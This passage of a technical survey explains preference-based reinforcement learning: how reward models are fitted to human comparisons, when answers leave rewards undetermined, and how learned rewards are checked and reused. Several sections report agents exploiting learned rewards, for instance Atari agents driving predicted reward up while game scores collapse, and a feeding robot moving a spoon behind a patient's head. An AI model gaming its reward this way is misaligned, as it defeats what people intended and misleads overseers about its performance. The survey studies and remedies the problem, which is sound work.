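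Methods that train on stored recordings use the fewest answers. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) starts with ten per task. The method uses a network pretrained on videos of human activity to measure how similar clips are, matches unlabelled clips to labelled ones, and copies the preferences across, producing artificial answers for 10,000 to 50,000 pairs. The resulting policies beat those of other methods that learn from recordings with few answers. The ten original answers were synthetic in the benchmarks, but the team also taught a real robot tabletop tasks with a little human input.

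#### How much of this involves people

According to *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026), most preference research in robotics gets its answers from a known reward because of the cost of asking people. *PAWS* (2026) compares methods at 50 and 500 preferences and takes its answers from the best-performing policy. *SPEAR* (2026) calls training with an idealised synthetic teacher unrealistic and uses vision-language models instead, though these also make mistakes and cost money to query.

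The best recent results with human answers therefore come mostly from other lines of work, including Yuan and colleagues' experiments with crowdsourced answers and Kazantzidis and colleagues' racing car, both described earlier. *OHP-RL* (2026) has a person supervise a real robot arm and treats each intervention as a preference. On three tasks, this sped up learning and reduced the interventions needed. None of these experiments tests whether PEBBLE's successors keep their advantage when ordinary people answer.

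### When the agent exploits the reward model

Training searches for behaviour with a high predicted reward, so it also finds behaviour that the reward model overrates. Suppose 1,000 behaviours are equally good, and the model's score for each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The top-scoring behaviour will appear better than average by about 3.2. A longer search through stranger behaviour increases this overestimate.

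Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, observed the problem in several games. Their agents first imitated an expert's recorded play, then learned from up to 6,800 comparisons, most of them synthetic. The researchers used an off-policy algorithm and avoided outdated rewards by computing the reward afresh each time the software sampled steps from the buffer, rather than storing it.

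Agents trained with both demonstrations and about 1,000 comparisons beat pure imitation in seven of nine games. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents made no progress without demonstrations, because random exploration rarely found anything worth comparing.

Ibarz and colleagues then froze the reward models from their most successful runs and trained new agents on them from scratch. This never improved the results significantly, even though a finished model should have made learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agents did much worse, and their predicted reward kept rising while their game scores collapsed. The learned rewards generally matched the true reward well over long stretches of play but less closely over short ones, and the agents could exploit rewards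 that arrived at slightly the wrong moment.

Outside a game, there is no score to reveal this. The warning sign is a predicted reward that keeps rising while people's ratings of new clips fall.

#### Asking about new behaviour

The most direct remedy for exploits of the reward model is to keep asking people about new clips. Once an exploit becomes common, it appears in the clips, people mark it down, and the reward model gives it a lower reward after the next fit. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only when the reward model was frozen. With fresh answers, scores sometimes fell while predicted reward rose, especially when some answers were wrong, but the drops were temporary. This remedy works only if annotators keep up with the agent. In these experiments, they labelled new clips about every six hours.

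Fresh answers don't help if the annotator rewards the wrong thing. In Pong and Breakout, the human annotator cared more about hitting the ball than scoring points, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by dropping the ball for an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotator penalised deaths, which the game doesn't, and the agent became passive. Human answers led to clearly worse play than synthetic ones in all three games. Random mistakes in 5% to 10% of human answers were part of the reason in Montezuma's Revenge.

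#### Averaging several models

In the example with 1,000 behaviours, averaging an ensemble of three models with independent errors would cut the best behaviour's false lead from about 3.2 to 1.9. Real ensembles gain less, because their members learn from overlapping answers and may all be wrong about behaviour that nobody has rated. The agent can also act more cautiously where estimates disagree. *OPRIDE* (2026), a method for stored recordings, uses the variance of its estimates to decide how heavily to discount future rewards.

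#### Limiting drift

The agent can also pay a penalty for departing from a known policy π₀, such as one that imitates demonstrations:

reward for training = predicted reward − η × log(π(a|s) / π₀(a|s))

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the new policy takes action a in state s, and η sets the strength of the penalty. An action that the new policy takes ten times as often as the old one incurs a penalty of 2.3η. The penalty keeps the agent near behaviour that the reward model has some basis for scoring, and is common in language-model training.

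The strength of this training term is hard to choose. Ibarz and colleagues used a different term with a similar effect, which pulled the agent towards the expert's moves. Phasing it out improved the agent's play in Enduro, where the expert played poorly, but reduced its scores in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the demonstrations were essential.

Refitting can also make the reward model itself drift. In *FLoRA*, Marta, Holk and colleagues (2025) started with a robot that could close a drawer and used 200 synthetic answers to teach it to close the drawer from the right. Ordinary refitting left high rewards in only a small region of states and actions. The robot learned to avoid the left side, but could end up pushing the table instead of the drawer. They instead froze the original network and trained a small set of additional parameters. On the drawer task, the combined reward for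 the original task and the new style was then about 19% higher on average than with the alternatives.

### Learning the policy without a reward model

Exploitation of this kind requires a reward model to exploit. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, remove it by assuming that people answer by regret. The regret of a step is the negative of its optimal advantage. If the agent also receives a bonus for keeping its actions random, with strength α, then the best policy π* satisfies

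optimal advantage of action a in state s = α log π*(a|s)

The response model therefore no longer needs a reward:

P(1 beats 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(L₁ − L₂)))

L₁ is the sum of log π(a|s) over the actions in the first clip, and L₂ is the same sum for the second. The published version also discounts later steps. Suppose α is 1 and the current policy would take the two actions in the first clip with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4, and the two in the second with probabilities 0.5 and 0.1. The products are 0.20 and 0.05, so the predicted chance that a person prefers the first clip is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05) = 80%. Training adjusts the policy until such predictions fit people's answers, using the same cross-entropy loss as before. The undetermined constant c disappears because a policy's probabilities must sum to one. Direct preference optimisation, a method for language models, is a special case in which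 each clip is one step long and both start from the same state.

The method outperformed learning a reward model and then applying reinforcement learning on five of six simulated robot-arm tasks with synthetic answers. When learning from images, it ran 1.6 times as fast and used less than a quarter of the parameters, but its success rates were only about equal when there was one comparison for every two clips. The synthetic answers were based on regret, which matches the method's assumption.

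Hejna and colleagues also used human answers, collected for the Preference Transformer experiments. A score of 100 is again expert level.

| Recorded runs | Human answers | Per-step reward model | Preference Transformer | Contrastive preference learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, with expert runs | 100 | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker, from earlier training | 500 | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopper, with expert runs | 100 | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
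| Hopper, from earlier training | 500 | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

The result on the second row may have been poor because the person answering followed rules planned in advance, which may not match regret. With so few answers, the researchers also had to fit a separate model that predicted preferences between whole clips and use it to label many more pairs. This model brings back some of the complexity the method was meant to remove, although it gives no rewards to individual steps.

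Contrastive preference learning has no reward model to score new runs, so it learns only from the recorded clips. Many policies can fit a small set of answers equally well, including some that favour actions absent from the recordings. Hejna and colleagues therefore give the losing clip less weight in the loss, which favours policies that stay close to the recorded actions. The method also produces no reward function to inspect or to reuse on a robot with different dynamics, only a policy that combines what people want with how to achieve it in one particular environment.

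## What answers cannot settle, and how to check a learned reward

A reward model can predict every answer correctly and still lead the agent to the wrong policy, because two reward functions can produce the same answers but have different best policies. Collecting more answers of the same kind doesn't help. A reward function is *identifiable* from a certain kind of answer if unlimited answers of that kind would narrow it down enough to determine the best policy. Identifiability depends on the clips and, less obviously, on the mistakes people make.

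### A constant that can reverse the task

The constant that equal-length comparisons can't determine matters when episodes can end early. Suppose a robot gets a reward of −1 for each move until it reaches an exit three moves away. It should go straight to the exit, for a total of −3. Adding 2 to the reward for every move changes none of the equal-length comparisons, but the robot now earns +1 per move. The direct route earns 3 and a hundred moves of wandering earn 100, so the robot gets the most reward by never reaching the exit.

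If episodes can't all be the same length, you can determine the constant by letting clips run past the end of an episode and giving the empty steps zero reward. For example, suppose the robot reaches the exit on its first move in one three-step clip and wanders throughout another. At −1 per move, the clips total −1 and −3, so the person should pick the first 88% of the time. At +1 per move, they total 1 and 3, and the person should pick the first only 12% of the time.

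Very short clips can also leave the best behaviour undetermined. Suppose a robot can drop off a ledge, which gives a reward of −3 and ends the episode, or go down a two-step ramp. If each ramp step gives −1, the ramp is better, with a total of −2. If each step gives −2, the ramp totals −4 and the ledge is better. In one-step clips, a ramp step beats the drop in both cases, so even error-free answers can't determine which route is better. Knox and colleagues show how to construct such a case for any fixed clip length. One-step clips also can't reveal the discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1 by which many algorithms multiply rewards for each step of delay, because a single step involves no delay and γ therefore doesn't affect its partial return.

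### The gamble

Knox and colleagues also describe a choice between a safe action, which gives a reward of 0, and a risky one, which is equally likely to give a positive reward or −10. If the positive reward is 11, the risky action averages 0.5, so the agent should take it. If it is 9, the average is −0.5, so the agent should choose the safe action.

A person who sees clips of the three outcomes and compares their partial returns without error prefers the win to the safe outcome and the safe outcome to the loss, whether the win is worth 11 or 9. These answers give the order of the outcomes but not how much their returns differ, and a decision under risk depends on those differences.

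How often people make mistakes can show how far apart two returns are, because under the Bradley-Terry model people make more mistakes when the returns are close. A rather unreliable person, with a rationality coefficient of 0.1, chooses the safe outcome over the loss 73% of the time. They choose the win over the safe outcome 75% of the time if the win is 11, and 71% if it is 9. The agent should therefore gamble only if the person chooses the win over the safe outcome more consistently than the safe outcome over the loss. Telling 75% from 73% takes thousands of answers, and the difference is even harder to detect with a more reliable person. With a coefficient of 1, they would wrongly reject the win about once in 60,000 answers if it is 11, and once in 8,100 if it is 9.

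This also works only if the error rate depends on the gap. A synthetic teacher that flips 5% of its answers at random prefers the win 95% of the time in both cases, so its errors provide no information about the gap.

A researcher could instead ask people directly to compare the safe outcome with an even chance of either of the other two. Hwang and colleagues' comparisons between groups of runs partly do this, because a group shows how often a policy's runs turn out badly.

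### Answers about decisions

The problem also disappears if people judge decisions instead of outcomes. With a win of 11, gambling has a regret of 0 however it turns out, and playing safe has a regret of 0.5. With a win of 9, the regrets are swapped. Someone who answers by regret without error will therefore prefer a losing gamble to the safe action when the win is 11, and the safe action to a winning gamble when it is 9, so one answer is enough to tell the two cases apart. Answers based on the change in expected return would not distinguish them, because that measure includes luck and ranks the three outcomes in the same order in both cases.

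Knox and colleagues prove that regret-based answers always identify the set of best policies, even if some answers are wrong. The proof requires that the segment with lower regret wins more than half the time and that segments with equal regret each win half the time. Regret is never negative, and it is zero only if every action in the segment is a best action. With unlimited answers, a segment therefore consists entirely of best actions exactly when no other segment beats it more than half the time. Any reward function that reproduces the answers must give the same set of these segments, and so the same best actions in every state.

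The theorem has demanding assumptions:

- Every possible pair of segments of the chosen length appears infinitely often.
- People answer by regret, which requires them to recognise a good decision. Regret described people better than partial return in the delivery game, but still loosely.
- The software fits the same regret model and can consider every possible reward function and discount factor.

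A few hundred answers about a half-trained agent fall far short of the first condition. The result also covers only the best policies. Two reward functions with the same best policies may rank all other policies differently, and training usually ends at a policy that is not one of the best.

### Differences that don't matter

Some uncertainty about the reward is harmless. Doubling every reward, for example, leaves the best policy unchanged. A less obvious example is *potential shaping*, which changes the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a to

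r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential Φ can be any function that gives each state a number, as long as it is zero where an episode ends. In the exit example, suppose γ = 1 and Φ is minus the number of moves needed to reach the exit. A move towards the exit raises Φ by 1, so its reward rises from −1 to 0. A move away lowers Φ by 1, so its reward falls from −1 to −2.

Over a complete run, the potentials of all the states in between cancel out, so every run that starts three moves from the exit gains 3. The direct route's total reward rises from −3 to 0 and a five-move route's from −5 to −2, so their ranking stays the same. The shaped rewards also equal the optimal advantages from the earlier corridor example, which explains why using advantages as rewards does so little harm.

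In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out which changes to a reward function would leave different kinds of answers unchanged. They assume that people judge behaviour by its return, that the discount factor γ is known and that the number of answers is unlimited. In the table, "shaping" means potential shaping with the same potential in every starting state.

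| Kind of answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Clips of any length, with Bradley-Terry errors | Rewards for impossible steps |
| Complete runs, with Bradley-Terry errors | Shaping, and rewards for steps the agent can never reach |
| Clips of any length, without errors | Scale and rewards for impossible steps, and in some environments much more |
| Complete runs, without errors | At least shaping, scale and rewards for unreachable steps |
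| Odds over complete runs, without errors | Shaping, scale and rewards for unreachable steps |

The first row leaves so little undetermined because it allows comparisons between clips of different lengths, even between a single step and an empty clip, and these comparisons fix the constant. It also assumes the rationality coefficient is known, which fixes the scale. As in the gamble, answers with errors are more informative than answers without them.

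If the aim is to find the best policy in the environment where people gave their answers, everything left open in the first, second and last rows is harmless. The exception is error-free comparisons of single outcomes, which may not determine the best choice between gambles. The best policy also stays the same if the reward changes but each action's average reward does not. At even odds, for example, a reward of 0.5 for every gamble, win or lose, leads to the same choice as a reward of 11 for a win and −10 for a loss. If the odds change, the choices may differ.

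This suggests not asking about differences that don't affect behaviour. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, choose the question whose answer should leave the remaining candidate reward functions as similar as possible in their effects. The designer defines similarity, for instance as ranking trajectories in the same order. In their experiments, this method was up to 85% better at learning rewards for new domains than choosing questions by information gain.

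### Checking the learned reward

In practice, answers are limited and people don't follow any response model exactly, so a designer has to test the fitted reward. It makes sense to start with quick checks that don't need a trained agent.

#### Accuracy on held-out comparisons

This check quickly detects a reward model that has memorised its data or lacks an important feature. It can't detect a wrong constant if all the clips are equally long, and it can't distinguish a win of 9 from a win of 11. Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2023) also point out in *STARC* that accuracy on one set of clips doesn't guarantee accuracy on the different behaviour that training will produce. The test should therefore include clips from the latest agent and runs that end early.

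The reward trees for the flying tasks showed that better accuracy doesn't guarantee a better policy. Bewley and colleagues also found that models that ranked trajectories about equally well could differ in how closely they matched the true reward at each step. Low accuracy is a good reason to stop and collect better answers, but a model with high accuracy still needs to go through the next check.

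#### Distance from another reward function

On a benchmark, researchers can compare the learned reward directly with the true one. Subtracting one from the other doesn't work, because harmless shaping or a change of scale can make equivalent rewards look far apart. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC that removes both. It first replaces each reward R(s, a, s′) with

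C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random. If shaping has lowered the reward for every step out of state s, then subtracting the average reward for leaving s cancels the change. The term for leaving s′ does the same at the other end of the step, and the last term removes any constant. EPIC then measures the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of steps:

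distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

Equivalent rewards have an EPIC distance of 0, unrelated ones about 0.71 and opposite ones 1. If a reward depends only on the state reached, the adjustment only subtracts a constant, so EPIC reduces to a correlation between the two rewards, as *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes.

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on a task in which a point must move around a wall to reach a goal. They learned rewards from synthetic data in several ways and trained nine agents on each. They also built a "mirage", a copy of the true reward with an even larger reward at a remote spot behind the wall. The table shows each reward's distance from the true one, measured on steps from random behaviour, an expert and a mixture of the two.

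| Reward | Random steps | Expert steps | Mixed steps | Average return of the agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 |
| Fitted to numerical rewards | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −5.5 |
| Fitted to comparisons | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.6 |
| Inferred from demonstrations, using states | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 |
| Inferred from demonstrations, using states and actions | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.89 | −30.7 |
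| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −30.4 |

Among the learned rewards, those with a small distance also produced good agents. The mirage looked harmless on random and expert steps because those hardly ever reach the remote spot, but agents trained on it did very badly. The sample therefore has to cover everything a trained agent might do, which nobody knows in advance.

Gleave's team also prove a limit on the damage. Training on the learned reward instead of the true one costs at most

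16K × (size of the true reward) × distance / (1 − γ)

in return, where K grows if the sample under-represents what the two best policies do. This is a loose guarantee. If the true reward is always 1 or −1, no two policies can differ by more than 2 / (1 − γ), so even with K = 1 the formula is informative only for distances below 0.125.

EPIC also can't distinguish two rewards that differ by the same amount at every step, because it removes constants. When episodes can end early, that difference can determine whether the robot heads for the exit or keeps wandering.

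Its random pairs of states also include steps that can't happen, such as jumping across the room, where a neural network's output may be meaningless. A successor called DARD averages only over steps that the dynamics allow. Skalse and colleagues' STARC distances also use the dynamics. One version replaces each reward with

average over S′ of [R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′) − V(s)]

where V is the expected return of a fixed policy, such as acting at random, and S′ is the state that follows. This measures how much better an action is than that policy's usual behaviour. The software then rescales the results to a standard size and measures how far apart they are.

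A STARC distance is zero only if two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Skalse's team prove that a small distance guarantees a small worst-case loss and that a large distance means some choice of policies would lead to a large loss. EPIC and DARD lack such two-sided guarantees. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD, and 0.86 for STARC. Distances are harder to estimate in continuous environments. On a simulated arm, a shaped copy of the true reward should have had a distance of 0 but was estimated at 0.90, compared with 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the reverse of the true one. The estimates ranked the three rewards correctly but were misleading as absolute distances.

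The biggest limitation of these distances is that they require a second reward function, and a backflip has no true one to compare with. Gleave and colleagues suggest measuring the distances between models learned by different methods, since a result that several methods reach is more likely to be correct. But if all the models were trained on answers from the same annotators, they may share a mistake.

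#### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, avoid the need for a true reward by comparing the learned reward with a person's ranking. The person ranks some complete runs, or whole distributions of runs, and software ranks the same items by return. The *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* is

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

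P is the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's. A score of 1 means full agreement, and −1 means a complete reversal.

For example, suppose a reward function gives a safe drive 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A driver who crashes one time in ten then averages 4, so the reward function ranks that driver above a parked car. Most people would rather stay parked. These four options form six pairs, and the reward function's ranking matches people's ranking on all but that one, so the score is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67.

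Without ties, the score is twice the accuracy minus one. Its advantage over the usual held-out accuracy comes from what people compare. Comparing distributions of runs reveals errors about risk, as in this example, and comparing runs of different lengths reveals a wrong constant in the reward. With −1 per move, a three-move run to the exit gets more total reward than a hundred-move run, but with +1 per move it gets less.

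The runs need to start from the same state or the same mix of states. Otherwise, harmless shaping can change the score. In the shaped version of the exit example, direct runs from three and six moves away both earn 0, although they originally earned −3 and −6. The runs also need to be varied. Muslimani's team collected runs from agents partly trained on different rewards, and in their small grid game, 12 runs gave scores close to those from 1,200.

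In that game, 11 practitioners chose between the two reward functions in each of several pairs. They picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time without the score and 93% of the time with it. But the "expert" ranking behind the score came from the game's own performance measure, so it contained no human error.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* reports a harder test, in which another 11 practitioners set eight reward weights for a simulated moon lander. One of the researchers had supplied the preferences by comparing 148 pairs of clips. All 11 practitioners could see the return of every clip under their current weights, and six also saw the score. Agents trained on those six people's final rewards touched down on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for agents trained on the other five's (p = 0.04). The size of the difference is very uncertain with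 groups this small, but a single summary number does seem to help people adjust a reward by hand.

The same researchers then trained reward models to maximise a smooth version of the score, called Soft-TAC:

average of y × tanh(α × lead in return)

Here y is 1 if the person preferred the first run and −1 otherwise, and α sets how sharply the curve rises. The curve flattens at both ends, so an answer that the model gets badly wrong has little influence on the fit, whereas with cross-entropy it would have a strong influence. On the moon lander, Soft-TAC led to 70% success and cross-entropy to 50%, a difference that could be due to chance. The standard hand-written reward led to 100%.

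Two other tasks used thousands of pairs per annotator, derived from people's ratings. On the hopping robot, average returns were 1,011 with Soft-TAC, 991 with cross-entropy and 2,540 with the true reward. On a reaching arm, they were −23, −31 and −3, in the same order. An agent can therefore perform far worse than it would with the true reward, even when its reward model was trained to agree with people as often as possible. Neither study establishes what score is high enough.

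#### Inspecting what the reward responds to

A designer can also look inside the reward model, as Bewley and colleagues did with their aircraft-chasing tree, which had missed the ideal distance. The tree's penalty for flying too low rested on 30 time steps from four trajectories. All 49 answers comparing those trajectories with ones that visited the neighbouring, higher region favoured the higher flight. A designer can easily trust a penalty with that much support, and can easily reject a high reward that rests on a single moment, like the tree's mistaken reward for being far away.

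Inspection is the best way to find a reward that depends on the wrong feature, because a test set can miss the error if all its clips happen to share that feature. But it is hard to judge from the rules alone how much a flaw will matter. The same tree used several features absent from the true reward, including whether the two aircraft were moving apart, yet the agent trained on it did slightly better than one trained on the true reward. The extra features may have made the task easier to learn.

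A neural network has no rules to read, so the designer has to test it on chosen cases, such as a robot standing still, or a near miss and a collision from the same angle. One useful test is to add up the predicted reward around a loop that achieves nothing, like one step forward and one back. In a task that should end, a positive total is a warning sign because the agent may repeat the loop for ever, as the experiments on small grids showed.

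#### Watching the trained agent

The most direct check is to have people judge the trained agent's behaviour. This is also the only check that tests the reward model on the behaviour it encourages. An exploit that appeared in no earlier clip will be visible, unless it happens off camera. The check takes a lot of resources because it requires training an agent first, and it can be dangerous on a physical robot.

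Checking a learned reward by watching the trained agent takes many runs, because rare failures matter. Bewley and colleagues plotted 500 flights by the agent trained on their best reward tree for the chasing task and found that it broke the altitude limit in eight. Somebody who watched ten flights would probably have seen none of these. Plots can also fail to show differences in score. On the formation-flying task, flights by the agent trained with a tree looked almost identical to those by the agent trained with a neural network, but the tree's agent scored worse on the true reward.

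An agent can behave badly even when the learned reward is good, because the reinforcement learning algorithm may have failed to find the behaviour the reward favours. To tell whether the algorithm or the reward model is at fault, a designer can take a run that people consider good, perhaps one controlled by hand, and compute its return under the learned reward. The algorithm is at fault if this run scores higher than the agent's runs, and the reward model is if it scores lower.

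An agent's good behaviour doesn't prove that its learned reward is right, either. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who likes state A best, then B, then C, and a learned reward that puts C ahead of B. The agent still goes to A, so nobody notices the error until A is out of reach. In their wall experiment, they inferred two rewards from demonstrations. The agents trained while these rewards were being learned earned about −5, close to the best possible, but new agents trained on the finished rewards earned −27 and −31.

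## Using a learned reward in a new setting

Collecting people's answers takes effort, so a designer may want to reuse a finished reward model in a new setting instead of starting again. At least five things can change between settings, and a reward model that still works after one of these changes may not work after another.

| What changes | Example | What the reward model needs |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | A new network learns from scratch in the same simulator | Sensible rewards for a beginner's behaviour as well as an expert's |
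| The dynamics or layout | Somebody moves the furniture | Rewards that don't depend on the old routes |
| The robot's body | A different arm takes over feeding a patient | Inputs that mean the same thing on both arms |
| The task | A robot that opens windows has to open doors | Something the two tasks have in common |
| The person | A new owner wants the drawer closed slowly | A quick way to adapt, because the old answers reflect someone else's taste |

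### Why a reward should carry over better than a policy

Unlike a policy, which suits one environment, a reward can describe good behaviour in many. In the delivery game that Knox and colleagues used, the rewards for coins and sheep don't depend on where they are. If the map changed, the old policy would keep making the turns it learned on the old map, but the same reward would still describe good driving, and a new round of training could use it to find the new best route.

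A similar problem arises in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to collect a coin. During training, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so an agent can learn to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. It then fails when the coin is placed elsewhere, even if its reward was correct during training. A designer who still has the correct reward can train a new agent on levels with the coin in other places.

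A learned reward works in a new setting only if the reward model has captured the cause of people's preferences. If every preferred clip shows the agent both running right and getting the coin, a reward for running right fits people's answers as well as a reward for getting the coin. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls learning the wrong reward in this way *reward confusion*. Training a new agent on the same reward can't correct the mistake, because the new agent would learn to run right too.

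A reward model can also fail in a new setting because its values depend on the layout of the old one. This can happen when software wrongly treats optimal advantages as rewards. In the earlier corridor, the advantages were 0 for a move towards the exit and −2 for a move away, and using them as rewards led to the best behaviour. Suppose that exit is three moves to the robot's right, and a second exit opens one move to its left. With the true reward of −1 per move, going left totals −1 and going right totals −3, so the robot should go left. With the old advantages, going left totals −2 and going right totals 0, so the robot goes right, to the farther exit.

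### A fresh agent in the same environment

The smallest change is to replace only the agent, perhaps with one that has a better learning algorithm or a larger network. Even this can fail, as it did in three of the Atari games that Ibarz and colleagues used.

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), McKinney, Krueger and colleagues looked for the causes, using a synthetic teacher that followed the Bradley-Terry model. On the simulated running robot HalfCheetah, they collected 2,000 comparisons each time but varied how long the original agent trained during collection. For each training length, they fitted ten reward models, froze them and trained five fresh agents on each. When the original agents trained for longer, they performed better, but the fresh agents performed worse.

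The clips may explain why. When the original agent trained for 8 million steps, most clips showed good running, whereas 1 million steps gave a more even spread from bad to good. McKinney and colleagues suspect that a reward model fitted to mostly good clips gives poor guidance to an agent that still runs badly. If so, a designer who plans to reuse a reward model should keep the early comparisons. Christiano and colleagues fitted their Atari rewards to only the latest 3,000 answers, which suits the agent in training but may leave a new agent with little to learn from.

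A second experiment used a grid with two rooms joined by a narrow gap, where the agent earned rewards for staying in the inner room. The original agents spent little time in the outer room, so the reward model had little data about it, and a single neural network sometimes gave high rewards there by accident. Some fresh agents did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. Averaging five networks reduced the accidental rewards, and every fresh agent then did at least as well as its original. Averaging hardly affected the original agents, so testing only those agents would not have revealed the benefit.

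Both experiments are small, and longer training did not harm fresh agents in a simpler grid. A more recent test had better results. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) trained fresh agents in traffic control, glucose monitoring and pandemic policy environments, using rewards that its method had corrected with feedback. The fresh agents were near-optimal in all three, but performance on glucose monitoring fell when the agent trained for many more steps than the agents used during reward learning. The paper therefore recommends training a fresh agent for the same number of steps.

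McKinney and colleagues argue that if a learned reward can't train a new agent from scratch, the method has learned a policy, and the reward only helped train it. That may be enough for a designer who will never change the robot or its surroundings. Anyone else should train at least one new agent with the reward model before relying on it.

### Accurate on held-out answers, wrong about the cause

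*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) shows how badly an accurate reward model can fail. In one task a simple arm had to reach a target, and in the other two a robot had to feed a patient or scratch a patient's itch. For each task, the researchers produced 324 trajectories by mixing an expert's actions with random ones in different proportions. A synthetic teacher then compared every pair without error, which gave 52,326 answers per task. The table compares agents trained on the learned reward with agents trained on the true one.

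| Task | Accuracy on held-out answers | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 93% | 1% | 97% |

The failing agents scored higher on the learned reward than the successful ones did (277 against 124 on the feeding task, for example), so the learning algorithm wasn't at fault. The environment hadn't changed, but the agents created a new setting by finding behaviour unlike anything in the clips.

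The reaching arm folded up and spun. In the training data, fast joint movement was slightly correlated with high reward, so the reward model gave a little reward for speed, and an arm can spin very fast. In the feeding task, most trajectories brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front, so the reward model rewarded moving the spoon further back, when it should have rewarded reducing the distance to the mouth. The robot moved the spoon past the patient's mouth and behind the head.

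More comparisons helped on some tasks but not on others. Increasing the number from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate from 6% to 60% at feeding, but only from 0% to 1% at scratching. Scratching depends on a combination of contact, movement and limited force. When the researchers added an input that recorded whether the robot had just scratched successfully, performance improved greatly.

Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint angles and speeds, also greatly improved the reaching arm's performance. It didn't help with feeding, because the position of the spoon relative to the mouth is relevant and the reward model used it wrongly. Removing too much can hurt performance. In a separate comparison on the feeding task, the robot succeeded 97% of the time when the reward model had information about the food, but only 4% when it didn't. Without that information, the robot brought the spoon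 to the mouth but spilled the food. An agent that couldn't observe the food still succeeded 99% of the time when it trained on the true reward, so the reward model may need information that the agent doesn't.

Tien and colleagues found that mistakes in the answers made the problem worse, with agents' performance falling sharply while the reward models' test accuracy stayed high. Some reward models with 99.5% accuracy on held-out answers produced worse agents than models trained on less data that had 98.5% accuracy.

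Two remedies from earlier sections also failed in these experiments. Tien and colleagues collected new answers about the latest policy's behaviour in each of 50 rounds, but the agent still performed poorly. They call this test preliminary, and new answers did prevent lasting exploitation in Ibarz and colleagues' Atari games, but a designer can't assume that more answers will eventually correct every accidental feature. A penalty for behaviour unlike the training data made the results worse, because the agent found ways to exploit the penalty as well.

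Simple rewards seem less vulnerable. HalfCheetah's true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed. Tien and colleagues trained a reward model for it on 52,326 comparisons of clips that ranged from random to expert behaviour, and the model gave the expert a clearly higher score than the agent trained on it. McKinney and colleagues' reward models failed on the same robot, but they were trained on far fewer comparisons, and the worst of them was trained mainly on clips of good running.

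### Changing the environment to separate two explanations

If two features always occur together, a comparison can't show which one people care about. Suppose the shortest route for a delivery robot is also the only one on asphalt. Someone who picks it may want a fast delivery or a smooth surface. Replacing the asphalt with grass in a simulator and asking again can show which.

Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *CRED*, automate this idea for rewards that are weighted sums of hand-chosen features:

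1. Software samples possible weights from its current beliefs and keeps a few very different sets.
2. For each set, it computes the trajectory that would be best if those weights were correct.
3. It scores every pair of these trajectories by information gain.
4. It repeats this in other versions of the environment, using the earlier scores to decide which version to try next.
5. A person compares the best pair found.

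The researchers first tested CRED with ten simulated users on a lunar lander, a robot arm carrying coffee over a cluttered table, and a delivery robot. CRED could change the wind, the positions of the objects on the table and the surfaces of the roads. The correlation between the learned and true rewards reached 0.998 for the lander, 0.98 for the arm and 0.91 for the delivery robot. A method that used only the average of its current estimates of the weights and never changed the environment levelled off at a correlation of around 0.6. Leaving out either the different sets of weights or the changes to the environment made learning slower or less accurate.

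Choosing environments at random was usually worse than searching for informative ones. The exception was the delivery task, where random routes in random environments did well, partly because they didn't have to reach the destination and so covered more combinations of features.

Twenty-five people then answered six questions per task for each of three methods. The table gives the median correlation between the learned reward and the one the researchers had in mind.

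| Method | Coffee | Delivery |
|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Random trajectories in random environments | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Average belief in a fixed environment | 0.51 | 0.38 |

Participants also found CRED's questions easier to answer. The differences in the table were all statistically significant except the one between CRED and random trajectories on the coffee task. The researchers told participants what to prefer, such as keeping the coffee away from electronics. The study therefore shows that people can answer these questions, but it doesn't test whether CRED can discover a preference nobody has put into words.

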